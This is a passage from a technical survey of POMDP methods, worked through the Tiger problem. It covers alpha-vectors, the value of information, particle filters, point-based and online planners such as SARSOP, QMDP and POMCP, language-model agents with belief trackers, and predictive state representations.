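where αₒ(s′) is the value, from state s′, of the plan that follows observation o. With no steps left, all values are 0. The list of numbers α(s), one for each state, is the plan's alpha-vector.

An agent with belief b does not know s, so for this agent the plan is worth Σₛ b(s) α(s), a linear function of the belief. With finitely many actions and observations there are finitely many plans, and the best value is the largest of these linear functions:

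Vₖ(b) = max over α of Σₛ b(s) α(s)

The maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear and convex. With two hidden states, its graph is made of straight segments whose slopes increase from left to right. Åström also studied the convexity of the loss function in a follow-up report, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete Stateinformation II* (1968).

In the Tiger problem with two steps left and no discounting, there are 27 plans, since the agent can choose among three actions now and among three after each growl. Five of them are enough:

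| Plan | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if it is on the right | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen, then open the left door | −101 | 9 | below 0.02 |
| Listen, then open the left door after a right growl or listen after a left growl | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Listen, then open the right door after a left growl or listen after a right growl | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
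| Listen, then open the right door | 9 | −101 | above 0.98 |

The two middle columns are the alpha-vectors. At p = 0.85 the fourth plan is worth 0.85 × 7.35 − 0.15 × 16.85, or about 3.7. The last plan ignores the growl because, if p is above 0.98, p stays above 0.9 even after a growl from the right. None of the other 22 plans is better than the best of these five at any p. For example, opening whichever door the first growl points away from is worth −7.5 in both states, so it is always worse than listening twice.

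There are 2,187 plans with three steps left and more than 14 million with four, but usually only a few matter. Exact planning algorithms try to find those few without listing the rest. When the problem has no fixed end, the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the value function for a long enough fixed horizon approximates it as closely as desired. In the Tiger problem, the number of pieces stays finite.

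### What information is worth

Convexity implies that free information never lowers the agent's expected value. Suppose the agent receives an observation that does not change the hidden state. Its current belief is then the average of the beliefs it might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each one is. At p = 0.5, for instance, a growl leads to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability, and these average to 0.5. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value of the average, so

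V(b) ≤ Σₒ P(o | b) V(bₒ)

where bₒ is the belief after observation o. The difference between the two sides is what the observation is worth.

With one decision left and p = 0.5, the agent's best value is −1, from listening. Hearing one growl without penalty beforehand would take p to 0.85 or 0.15, where listening is still best, so the growl is worth nothing. Two such growls agree with probability 0.745, in which case opening a door earns 6.7 on average. If they disagree, the agent listens and loses 1. The overall average is 4.7, so the pair of growls is worth 5.7. This exceeds the penalty of 2 for listening twice, so doing so is worthwhile. Being told the tiger's position would be worth 11, since the agent could then always earn 10.

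One growl on its own is worth nothing because the value function is a straight line between beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9, and both beliefs the agent could hold after hearing it lie on that line. Information has value only if it can change what the agent should do. An agent that judged each growl by its immediate benefit would have no reason to listen for the first, although the two together are worth far more than the penalty for listening twice. The dynamic program over beliefs avoids this mistake because it values the first growl by what the agent can do after the second.

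Spaan explains convexity by saying that an agent with less uncertainty can make better decisions, so beliefs close to certainty have high values. This is true on average over what the agent might learn, but not for every state. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the bowl-shaped value function can be tilted. For example, a machine known to be worn out is worth less than one in unknown condition, even though its owner knows what to do about it.

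### Beliefs over many states

A belief has one probability for each hidden state. Nguyen (2021), in *Converting POMDPs into MDPs Using History Representation*, therefore considers it unsuitable for large state spaces. A factory with ten machines, each in one of four conditions, has more than a million states, and the update must compute a probability for each. If the state includes continuous quantities such as position, no finite list of probabilities is enough.

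One remedy is to assume a shape for the belief, as the Kalman filter does with the normal distribution. This fails when the belief has several peaks. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot whose belief puts almost all its probability on the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, and a little on the fifth. A normal distribution would have to spread its probability over the floors in between.

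A particle filter does not need to assume a shape. It represents the belief by a sample of possible states, called particles, each with a weight. At every step the filter

1. moves each particle to a new state drawn at random from T, given the agent's action
2. weights each particle by the probability O of the actual observation in that state
3. draws a new sample from the weighted one, so that likely states get more particles and unlikely ones disappear (many filters do this only when a few particles carry most of the weight).

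In the Tiger problem, 100 particles might start with 50 on each side. After a growl from the left, each left particle gets weight 0.85 and each right particle gets 0.15, so the left side holds 85% of the total weight, as in the exact update.

The filter does not need to cover every state, but it can miss the true one. If K places are equally likely, J random particles all miss the true place with probability (1 − 1/K)ᴶ. With 1,000 places and 1,000 particles, this is about 37%. If all the particles miss and the sensor is exact, the observation gives every particle a weight of 0, and reweighting cannot recover the true place. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, use this case to show the limits of their own method. On a version of the Tiger problem in which the sensor is noisy and the tiger sometimes moves, they found that the error from using particles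 fell from 0.144 with 8 particles to 0.012 with 512, slightly faster than the inverse square root of the number of particles.

### When the agent does not know the model

The belief update uses the model. Subramanian and Mahajan object that an agent without a model therefore cannot observe its belief, which makes the belief a poor basis for learning while acting.

A wrong model can also reduce the agent's reward. Suppose a Tiger agent assumes that growls come from the correct side 85% of the time, when the true figure is 65%. After two growls from the left, it believes the tiger is there with probability 0.97, but the true probability is about 0.78. It opens the right-hand door expecting to gain 6.7 on average, a reward that exists only in its belief, and instead loses 14.7 on average. The lead d does not depend on the sensor's reliability, so an agent that learned by trial and error how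 large a lead to wait for could discover that two is too small.

The usual solution is to learn the model as well. Tan and Xu's algorithm does this by maximum likelihood, choosing the model under which the observations so far were most probable. It refits the model after 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, and keeps it fixed in between. Under the current model, it tracks the belief with particles and simulates possible futures to choose an action. Occasionally it acts at random so the data cover every action.

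Tan and Xu prove an upper bound on how much reward the algorithm loses compared with the best policy that knows the model. The bound has separate terms for errors from the learned model, the particles, the simulations and the search depth. On their version of the Tiger problem, the total loss from learning the model grew roughly as T^0.57 over T steps, so the average loss per step shrank as the agent gathered data.

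The proof assumes that the hidden state is partly reshuffled at every step, whatever the agent does, and that no observation rules out a state. The standard Tiger problem violates the first assumption, because listening leaves the tiger where it is. The guarantee does not apply when the agent must take special actions to gather information, as in many robot tasks.

Tan and Xu also tested a simplified version on simulated robots with position or velocity readings removed, comparing it with learners that build up a memory directly from reward. It was competitive on two of the four robots when data were scarce, and its results were mixed on a third. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it learned quickly, but in long runs the policy collapsed to average scores of −396 with position hidden and −518 with velocity hidden. After Tan and Xu changed the training, including updating the policy less often,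 the averages over the same stretch of training were 893 and 822. The tests do not satisfy the proof's assumptions. Tan and Xu also left out the search over future beliefs, so the algorithm did not weigh the benefit of gathering information.

### Deep policies on particle beliefs

The belief also keeps details that no reward depends on, such as the television picture in the heated room. Its defenders say this generality is useful. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, point out that engineers can replace a sensor or the filter without changing the policy, because the belief keeps the same meaning. After a failure, investigators can check whether the belief was wrong or the policy chose badly despite a good belief. Designers can also directly penalise a high probability of a dangerous state.

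A neural network policy still has to extract from the belief what matters for its task. Particles make this awkward because they have no natural order, whereas an ordinary network takes a fixed list of inputs and would treat a reshuffled sample as a different belief. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) uses one solution for safe control, which is to process each particle separately and keep only the largest value of each feature across all particles, so that their order doesn't matter.

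Gupta and colleagues compared nine such encoders, the components that turn a particle set into a list of numbers for the policy. They kept the filter, the policy network and the learning algorithm the same. They trained each combination of encoder and task five times from different random starts, and tested every trained policy on 300 episodes. Three of the eight tasks are versions of Ant Tag, in which Ant must find and touch a moving target that it can see only at close range. In three others, the agent uses noisy radio signals to look for survivors in an arena. It must either reach all five (Beacon Sweep) or pick out the one whose beacon transmits least often (Faint Beacon) or least precisely (Diffuse Beacon). In Odd–Even, the agent must name a hidden whole number between 1 and 50 from noisy readings that are odd if the number is odd and even if it is even. In Car–Flag, the agent isn't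 told which end of a track has the reward.

The table shows success rates in percent for two simple baselines and the Set Transformer, an encoder that compares particles with one another. For Beacon Sweep, the figures are the percentage of survivors reached. Gupta and colleagues trained the encoder in three ways: from reward alone, by first teaching it to reconstruct the particles, or by first teaching it to predict a label chosen for the task, such as the target's position. In the last two cases, they then kept the encoder fixed while the policy learned.

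| Task | Recent observations, no belief | Mean and covariance of the particles | Set Transformer, reward alone | Set Transformer, after reconstruction | Set Transformer, after task label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car–Flag | 80 | 80 | 100 | not run | not run |
| Ant Tag | 2 | 55 | 87 | 79 | 87 |
| Lantern Ant Tag (shorter sight) | 0 | 32 | 43 | 40 | 36 |
| Hideout Ant Tag (target in one of two dens) | 73 | 29 | 73 | 73 | 71 |
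| Odd–Even | 26 | 31 | 22 | 62 | 87 |
| Beacon Sweep | 24 | 22 | 21 | 87 | 100 |
| Faint Beacon | 12 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 88 |
| Diffuse Beacon | 14 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 91 |

Hideout Ant Tag shows how much information a crude summary of the belief can lose. Gupta and colleagues placed the dens so that two different situations give exactly the same mean and covariance, but the dens of each situation are deadly in the other. The policy given only the mean and covariance succeeded 29% of the time, and the other policies about 73%. The higher rate is close to the 74% chance that the target is in the more likely of its two dens, so the better policies may have searched only that den.

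Training on reconstruction helped on Beacon Sweep and Odd–Even but barely helped on Faint and Diffuse Beacon, where the agent has to compare clusters of particles. There the task label raised success from about 12% to about 90%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that an encoding that allows accurate reconstruction of the belief is not necessarily a good input for control. The policy received enough information in both cases, but it could use that information more easily with the task label. On Odd–Even, the baseline also had enough information, since it received every reading of the episode, but it succeeded only 26% of the time.

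Task labels have drawbacks too, since the designer must already know what matters for the task and have the answers to train on. A label can also teach the encoder to discard uncertainty that the agent needs. Deep Sets, a simpler encoder that adds up the particles' features, succeeded on Lantern Ant Tag 59% of the time when it learned from reward alone. After practice at predicting the target's position, it succeeded 30% of the time, because a single best guess gives the agent less guidance on where to search.

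The filter in these experiments used the true rules of each task, and in Odd–Even the belief was exact. The results therefore concern how a policy should use a good belief, not what happens when the agent has to learn the model used to compute it. They also come from one learning algorithm, and Gupta and colleagues leave other algorithms and larger problems to future work.

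## Planning methods that work on beliefs

Planning over beliefs means finding the plans that are best at some belief the agent might hold. The earliest planners cover every belief, which is feasible only for tiny problems. Later ones save work by considering fewer beliefs or by choosing one action at a time as the agent goes. All of them need the transition and observation probabilities, or at least a simulator that draws next states, observations and rewards.

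### Exact value iteration

With one decision left there is one alpha-vector per action, which is just the list of its rewards r(s, a). Exact value iteration then extends the plans backwards, one step at a time. Given a set V of alpha-vectors for k − 1 steps, it builds the set for k steps as follows:

1. For each action a, observation o and old vector α, compute g(s) = γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a) α(s′). This is what the old plan contributes from state s if the agent takes a and then sees o.
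2. For each action, pick one of these projected vectors for every observation and add them all to r(s, a). Repeat for every possible combination of picks.
3. Put the results for all actions together and prune, which means dropping each vector that is not the best at any belief.

Step 2 produces |A| × |V|^|O| vectors, where |A|, |V| and |O| are the numbers of actions, old vectors and observations. The table shows how the number of vectors grows in the Tiger problem without discounting.

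| Steps left | Vectors if the planner never prunes | Vectors built if it prunes at every step | Vectors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 75 | 7 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 147 | 5 |

A vector can be useless even if no single rival beats it in every state. With three steps left, one of the 75 candidates is worth −17.85 if the tiger is on the left and 6.35 if it is on the right. Two others are worth (−30.47, 7.75) and (−5.23, 4.95). Neither beats the first candidate in both states, but the (−30.47, 7.75) vector is at least as good when the probability that the tiger is on the left is at most about 0.1, and the (−5.23, 4.95) vector is at least as good otherwise. To catch such cases, the planner finds the belief at which a candidate beats all its rivals by the widest margin, and drops the candidate if that margin is not positive. This search is a linear program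 because every value is linear in the belief, and the planner has to solve one for each candidate it tests.

Spaan describes incremental pruning, which takes less computation. The planner combines the projected vectors for two observations and prunes the result, then adds the vectors for one more observation at a time, pruning after each. The final set is the same, but each linear program has fewer constraints. Even so, the exact method quickly becomes impractical as the number of observations grows. A problem with 5 actions and 30 observations has 5 vectors at the last step and about 5 × 10²¹ candidates one step earlier. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008) report in *SARSOP* that the best algorithms shortly before theirs could take hours to solve problems with a dozen states exactly.

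### Backing up only at reachable beliefs

Because most beliefs never occur, point-based methods choose a finite set of beliefs and compute the best vector only at those. For a belief b, the planner works out which belief would follow each action and observation, and picks the old vector with the highest value there. Combining these vectors with the reward r(s, a) gives one new vector per action, and the planner keeps the one with the highest value at b. This operation, called a backup, needs no linear program, and it produces at most one vector for each chosen belief.

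In the three-step Tiger problem, an agent that starts at p = 0.5 can hold only three beliefs after its first action: 0.15 or 0.85 after listening, and 0.5 after opening a door. Backups at these beliefs produce three of the five vectors in the table's second row. A final backup at 0.5 then gives 2.7, the same value as the exact method gives. The other two vectors are best only when p is below 0.02 or above 0.98, and the agent cannot be that sure after one growl.

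Because a backup yields a whole vector, it also gives a value for beliefs near b. Point-based methods rely on this to act well at beliefs outside the set, and Spaan notes that whether it works depends on the problem and the choice of beliefs. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) was the first such method to do well on a problem with hundreds of states. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* explains that PBVI alternates between adding beliefs and updating values, so the user can stop it at any time and trade quality for speed. Perseus, also point-based, backs up randomly chosen beliefs until the value of every belief in the set is at least as high as before. This often takes far fewer backups than there are beliefs, so the set can be much larger.

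### Choosing beliefs with upper and lower bounds

HSVI and SARSOP choose their beliefs using a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value. The lower bound comes from the alpha-vectors found so far. Each one is the value of a plan that the agent could follow, so the best plan is worth at least as much. The upper bound can start from the value that an agent would get if it saw the hidden state. In the Tiger problem with γ = 0.95, an agent that always listens gets −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20, which is a lower bound. An agent that sees the tiger gets 10 at every step, for a discounted total of 200, which is an upper bound. The best value at p = 0.5 is about 19.4.

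To narrow the gap between the bounds, both planners simulate a path from the starting belief. At each belief they follow the action with the highest upper bound, then the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap at the start. They then back up the beliefs on the path, which tightens both bounds. This improves the plan if the chosen action is the best one, and otherwise lowers that action's upper bound until another action's is higher. A gap t steps ahead counts for only γᵗ as much at the start, so the path can stop once the gap there is below ε/γᵗ, where ε is the target accuracy at the start.

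SARSOP tries to keep only the beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. If the upper bound on one action's value at a belief is below the lower bound on another's, no optimal policy takes the first action there, so SARSOP deletes all the beliefs sampled after that action. It also drops a vector when others give higher values around all the remaining beliefs, even if that vector is still the best elsewhere. It may sample deeper than the stopping rule requires if similar beliefs it has already sampled had high values, because a large reward may lie far from the start.

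Kurniawati and colleagues compared SARSOP with HSVI2, the strongest point-based planner they knew of, on six robot tasks. In Tag, a robot chases a target that moves away from it on a map of 29 positions, and it sees the target only when both are in the same position. In Rock Sample, a rover uses a noisy long-range sensor to decide which rocks are worth sampling.

| Task | States | SARSOP: reward and time | HSVI2: reward and time |
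|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 870 | −6.13 in 6 s | −6.40 in 7,200 s |
| Grasping a block | 1,253 | 320.0 in 8 s | 319.9 in 60 s |
| Underwater navigation | 2,653 | 722.6 in 72 s | 721.5 in 720 s |
| Following a person at home | 5,408 | 16.86 in 960 s | 16.88 in 2,880 s |
| Rock Sample, 7 × 7 map, 8 rocks | 12,545 | 21.27 in 400 s | 21.27 in 250 s |
| Exploration with an uncertain map | 15,517 | 1.58 million in 5,400 s | 1.43 million in 7,200 s |

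HSVI2 was faster on Rock Sample because it computes only the vector entries it needs, which helps when the agent sees part of the state exactly, as the rover sees its own position. Without this feature, HSVI2 scored only 18.98 after 400 seconds.

### The QMDP shortcut and its failure

QMDP is a much cheaper method, and it plans as if the agent will see the hidden state after its next action. It solves the ordinary MDP in which the state is visible, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each state and action. The agent then tracks its belief and takes the action with the highest average,

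Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

QMDP takes account of current uncertainty, unlike acting on the most probable state alone, and its policy for the Tiger problem is optimal. It gives every action the same future value, 0.95 × 200 = 190, because an agent that could see the tiger would earn 200 from the next step on. It therefore compares only immediate rewards, as an agent with one decision left would, and opens a door only after hearing two more growls from one side than from the other.

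This success is an accident of the problem, because the only alternative to opening a door is an action that gathers information. Suppose the agent can also wait, which gives no reward, no penalty and no information, and leaves the tiger where it is. At p = 0.5, QMDP computes these values:

| Action | Immediate reward | Assumed future value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Listen | −1 | 190 | 189 |
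| Open either door | −45 | 190 | 145 |

The agent therefore waits. Its belief stays at 0.5, so it keeps waiting for ever and earns nothing, while the policy of listening until one side leads by two is worth 19.4. QMDP never chooses to listen, because it assumes that the agent will learn the state after its next action, whichever action it takes.

SARSOP can start from the same optimistic values without getting stuck, because it revises them. On its first pass it also tries waiting, which lowers the upper bound at p = 0.5 from 200 to 190. On the next pass, waiting leads back to that belief, so it is worth at most 0.95 × 190 = 180.5. Listening leads to p = 0.15 or 0.85, where the upper bound is still 197, so it is worth at most about 186, and the planner tries it next. However, Kurniawati and colleagues report that FSVI, which uses the visible-state solution to decide which beliefs to sample,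 performs worse when a task needs a long series of actions to gather information.

QMDP can work well when information arrives whatever the agent does, as in aircraft collision avoidance. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the collision avoidance system ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and RTCA, a US standards body for aviation electronics, published the standard for the large-aircraft version in 2018. Engineers model an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP whose state includes their relative altitude, their vertical speeds and the time until they are closest. They solve it in advance and store the expected cost of each advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", in a table. In flight, the system estimates the state from noisy surveillance data, averages the stored costs over the states the aircraft might be in, and issues the advisory with the lowest average cost, which may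 be no advisory. This is the QMDP rule with costs in place of rewards. The rule ignores the value of gathering information, but this does little harm here because surveillance data arrive roughly every second without the pilots having to manoeuvre.

### Searching while the agent acts

Point-based planners compute a whole policy before the agent starts. An online planner instead spends a second or so before each action on the belief that the agent holds now. POMCP, which Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, presented in 2010, does this with random simulations and builds a tree whose nodes are histories. Each simulation has the same steps:

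1. Draw a hidden state from the particles that represent the current belief.
2. At history h, take the action with the highest V(ha) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha)). Here V(ha) is the average total reward of earlier simulations that took a after h, N counts visits, and c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried.
3. Ask the simulator for a next state, an observation o and a reward, and move to the history hao.
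4. On reaching a history that is not in the tree, add it and finish the simulation with simple or random actions.
5. Update the averages and counts of every history on the path.

When planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return and receives a real observation. The subtree below this action and observation becomes the next search tree, and the simulated states stored at its root become the new particles, so POMCP needs neither a table of probabilities nor a separate belief update.

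Each simulation specifies where the tiger is, but POMCP chooses actions using only the history. All simulations with a history of one growl from the left contribute to the same averages, and in 15% of them the tiger is on the right. The search therefore finds that listening again is better than opening a door. POMCP can account for the value of gathering information, which QMDP cannot. Silver and Veness prove that, if the belief is correct, the estimated values converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows.

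In 2010 POMCP made it possible to plan in much larger problems. On a Rock Sample problem with 247,808 states, Silver and Veness report a score of 20.0 with one second of planning per action, against 21.6 for SARSOP after about 1,000 seconds of advance computation. With four seconds per action, POMCP matched SARSOP. In a version of the game Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states, it sank all the ships more than 50 shots sooner than random play, though simulations without a search tree did almost as well. The tree helped more in a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, where the player senses only nearby walls, food and ghosts. Without hints about good moves, POMCP scored 260 on average and simulations without a tree scored 130. With hints, POMCP scored over 300 and simulations without a tree scored 230.

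POMCP's search tree branches over many observations, so few simulations reach any one history more than a few steps ahead. DESPOT limits the branching by fixing K scenarios in advance. Each scenario consists of a starting state and all the random numbers that will determine what happens. Given a sequence of actions, each scenario produces exactly one sequence of observations, so the tree has at most K branches for each action sequence. Tag, with 5 actions and 30 observations, has about 3.4 million three-step histories, but 500 scenarios can produce at most 62,500 of them. DESPOT also penalises large plans, because a detailed plan may fit the chosen scenarios by luck.

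With continuous observations, such as distances, no two simulations produce exactly the same number, so the search never returns to a history. Planners such as POMCPOW therefore let the number of observation branches at a node grow only slowly with the number of visits, and send later simulations down existing branches. They weight each simulated state by how likely it was to produce that branch's observation.

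### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to use parallel hardware. Ordinary tree search is hard to run in parallel because each simulation chooses its actions using averages from earlier simulations, so the processes must keep waiting for one another. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) presents VOPP, a planner in which each simulation instead draws its actions at random, giving higher probability to those with higher preference scores. Tens of thousands of simulations can do this simultaneously on a graphics processor (GPU). The planner then updates the scores of all histories of the same length in a single operation, working back from the longest.

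Hoerger and colleagues compared VOPP with POMCP, DESPOT and HyP-DESPOT on two problems. HyP-DESPOT runs DESPOT's simulations on a GPU but searches the tree on the main processor. In Navigation, a robot crosses a partly known map with about 4 × 10³⁹ possible states. In the other problem, two rovers sample 20 rocks together and have 625 joint actions. The table shows the average discounted reward over 200 trials for each planning time per step.

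| Planner | Navigation, 0.01 s | Navigation, 1 s | Two rovers, 0.01 s | Two rovers, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 8.8 | 11.9 | 31.1 | 58.8 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 3.1 | 9.3 | 14.3 | 47.9 |
| DESPOT | 0.3 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| POMCP | −2.1 | −0.5 | −588.3 | 6.7 |

On the two-rover problem, VOPP scored 50.0 with 0.05 seconds per step, slightly more than HyP-DESPOT scored with one second. With ten seconds per step, DESPOT scored 27.9 and POMCP 10.3, both less than VOPP scored with 0.01 seconds. Tuning may explain part of the gap, since Hoerger and colleagues tuned VOPP and POMCP but ran the two DESPOT planners with their developers' settings. VOPP also needs a simulator that can run in large batches. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), which plans for self-driving cars, argues that GPUs lose efficiency when simulations branch in different directions, as they often do in traffic, so it runs its parallel planning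 on CPUs.

VOPP assumes that someone has written the simulator. *VOiLA* (Hoerger, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with neural networks trained on 50,000 steps of random behaviour in a detailed robot simulation. The training data include the hidden state. The method first trains diffusion models, which generate varied outcomes but are slow, and then trains small networks that imitate them and run up to 105 times faster. A third network gives the particle filter a score for how well an observation fits a state.

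In VOiLA's main test, a four-legged robot with a camera had to reach a goal without knowing where it was or which of five wall layouts it was in. All methods trained on two of the layouts. On those, VOiLA reached the goal in 94% of trials, and two reinforcement learning methods with memory, DreamerV3 and a recurrent actor-critic, reached it in 86% to 98%. On one new layout, which needs a different route, VOiLA succeeded in 98% of trials and both reinforcement learning methods in none. On the other two new layouts, VOiLA succeeded in 84% and 88%, and the reinforcement learning methods in 38% to 70%. VOiLA had some advantage on the new layouts because its state space lists all five, so its belief could include walls that were absent from its training. It also took a second to plan each step, compared with a hundredth of a second for the reinforcement learning methods. In a separate test, a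 real robot using models trained only in simulation found a hidden object in all ten runs.

Planning time matters less if a network can learn to copy the planner. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) trains a policy to imitate a planner that works on beliefs. In the test, a robot must search several rooms for a hint, given as an image or in words, and then approach the marker it describes. After some further reinforcement learning, the imitating policy succeeded more than 90% of the time. Policies trained by reinforcement learning alone never exceeded 5%, although they had at least 50% more simulated experience.

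### Language models with an explicit belief tracker

A language model acting as an agent usually reads a growing text log of its actions and observations, which is its full history. It may respond differently to two logs even when they lead to the same belief. In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), a separate program instead updates the belief exactly with Bayes' rule, using a known POMDP model. The language model sees only the resulting probabilities and picks the action.

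They tested the design with GPT-4o on the Tiger problem, over 40 episodes in which the agent had heard one growl before its first decision. One baseline received only the latest observation, and another kept a description of its belief in ordinary words. Both opened a door immediately in every episode, succeeded 80% of the time and had an average discounted return of −12.0. With the belief tracker, the model listened 1.45 more times on average, succeeded 95% of the time and had an average return of 3.1.

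The gain is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The confidence intervals for the returns overlap, and the same system succeeded only 84% of the time in a second run of 25 episodes. On a harder task, in which the agent probes a simulated computer network with 64 hidden states, the average returns were −2.8 with the tracker, 7.9 with the belief in words and −5.4 with the latest observation alone, but these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. When different histories led to the same belief, however, using the tracker made choices more consistent than using the belief in words.

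Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the combined system is a policy on beliefs and conclude that it inherits the optimality guarantees of POMDP theory. But the theory guarantees only that some policy on beliefs is optimal, and the language model still has to find it. Any rule that depends only on the belief is a policy on beliefs, even one that always opens the left door. Chattopadhayay and Halder's experiments also omit QMDP and POMCP, which they had planned to run. On the Tiger problem, QMDP uses the same belief tracker and plays optimally without a language model.

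A language model can also help build the model that a planner needs. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes Pinductor, a system that does this for POMDPs from observations alone. A particle filter then tracks the belief, and a conventional planner chooses the actions. The comparison system, POMDP Coder, works the same way but has access to the hidden states while it learns. When the researchers tuned how strongly the planner should explore, the best setting was zero for POMDP Coder and one for Pinductor. They attribute the difference to Pinductor's need to explore to resolve its uncertainty about the state.

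## Keeping forecasts of what can be observed

A belief assigns probabilities to states that the agent never sees. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002), in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed keeping probabilities of future observations instead. In their view, the hidden states of a POMDP are the modeller's hypothesis about what generates the data, whereas the agent can check a forecast against what it later observes. In the Tiger problem, the agent never sees the tiger while it listens, but it can count how often a left growl follows when it has forecast one with probability 0.745.

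Littman and colleagues hoped that such models would also be easier to learn. An algorithm that fits hidden states to data begins with interchangeable states and tends to settle on a poor solution unless its initial estimate is close to a good one. An agent that keeps a window of recent events avoids this problem but forgets whatever falls outside the window. A predictive state also consists of observable quantities, but the agent updates it with each new observation, as it would a belief, so it can carry information for any length of time.

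### Tests and core tests

A test t is a sequence of actions with an observation after each one, such as "listen, left growl, listen, left growl". P(t | h) is the probability that these observations appear after history h if the agent takes these actions whatever it sees along the way.

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012; first presented in 2004) arranges these probabilities in a matrix with one row for each history and one column for each test. This infinite matrix describes the system completely without mentioning a hidden state. The table shows a corner of it for the Tiger problem, where L stands for listening and hearing a growl on the left, and R for listening and hearing a growl on the right.

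| History | L | R | L then L | L then R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3725 | 0.1275 |
| One left growl | 0.745 | 0.255 | 0.6175 | 0.1275 |
| Two left growls | 0.8289 | 0.1711 | 0.7014 | 0.1275 |
| One right growl | 0.255 | 0.745 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |

In every row, the third column is 0.8725 times the first minus 0.1275 times the second, and the fourth is 0.1275 times the sum of the first two. The probability of every other test, including those that open doors, is also a fixed weighted sum of the probabilities of L and R. The rank of the matrix, here 2, is the smallest number of columns that generate all the others in this way. The tests for such a set of columns are called core tests, and their probabilities make up the predictive state.

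### Updating the forecasts

Suppose the agent takes action a and observes o. The new probability of a core test q is

P(q | hao) = P(aoq | h) / P(ao | h)

where aoq is the test that starts with a and o and continues with q. Both terms on the right are probabilities of tests after the old history, so the agent can compute them as weighted sums of its current forecasts.

In the Tiger problem, let L and R be the probabilities that the next growl comes from the left and from the right. A left growl changes L to (0.8725 L − 0.1275 R) / L. Starting from 0.5, L rises to 0.745 after one left growl and 0.829 after two. If the second growl comes from the right instead, L returns to 0.1275 / R = 0.1275 / 0.255 = 0.5. The forecasts contain the same information as the belief, because L = 0.15 + 0.7p, where p is the probability that the tiger is on the left.

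One of the weights is negative. Predictive states are more general than beliefs because they allow negative weights, whereas a belief update contains only probabilities. Singh and colleagues cite a system devised by Herbert Jaeger that has rank 3, yet no POMDP with finitely many hidden states can reproduce it.

### Why core tests never outnumber hidden states

In a POMDP, the probability of a test after history h is an average over the hidden states:

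P(t | h) = Σₛ b(s) P(t | s)

P(t | s) is the probability of test t if the world is in state s. With n hidden states, every row of the matrix is therefore a weighted average of the same n rows, so the matrix has rank at most n. In the Tiger problem, the two underlying rows begin 0.85, 0.15, 0.7225 and 0.1275 if the tiger is on the left, and 0.15, 0.85, 0.0225 and 0.1275 if it is on the right.

Littman and colleagues use this argument to search for core tests when the POMDP is known. The search starts from the empty test and adds an action and an observation to the front. Each test has a list of success probabilities, one for each hidden state, and the search keeps the longer test if its list is not a weighted sum of the lists for the tests already kept. It then extends each kept test in the same way. It stops with at most n tests, none longer than n steps.

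The number of forecasts can fall further if the agent may combine them in nonlinear ways. In the float/reset problem, a marker sits on a line of five positions. "Float" moves it one step left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the far right. The agent observes 1 only if it resets when the marker is already there, and 0 otherwise. As the number of floats since the last reset rises from zero, the chance that another reset gives 1 goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, falling towards 0.2. Remembering a fixed number of recent steps is not enough, because the run of floats can be longer than that.

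A linear predictive state needs five core tests here, but in principle two forecasts are enough to identify the place in the series: the chance of a 1 if the agent resets now, and the chance if it floats once first. Singh and colleagues describe a ring of k bits that the agent can rotate, seeing only one bit at a time. They report that the linear version needs 2ᵏ core tests and a nonlinear one needs k + 1. With 20 bits, that is about a million against 21. They left general methods for finding such compact states to later work.

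### How rewards enter

Core tests determine both the next observation and their own next values, so a predictive state always has the self-prediction property. It is not necessarily reward-sufficient, because Littman and colleagues aimed only at prediction and their formulation has no rewards.

In the problem with two identical-looking states, the agent always receives the same observation, so every test has probability 1 after every history, and the predictive state is constant. Which action will be rewarded next depends on the agent's last action, which the predictive state does not record, so an agent that keeps only the forecasts can do no better than choose at random. Baisero and Amato use a problem with a single observation to prove that the expected reward may not be a function of the forecasts at all, linear or not.

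The difficulty disappears when there are as many core tests as hidden states. In the Tiger problem, the expected reward of opening the right door is 33.6 L − 123.6 R, which gives the familiar −6.5 after one left growl. With fewer core tests, a weighted sum of forecasts gives an action's expected reward only if the same weights, applied to the core tests' success probabilities in each hidden state, give the action's reward in that state. Baisero and Amato checked 63 standard problems, and 8 failed this condition.

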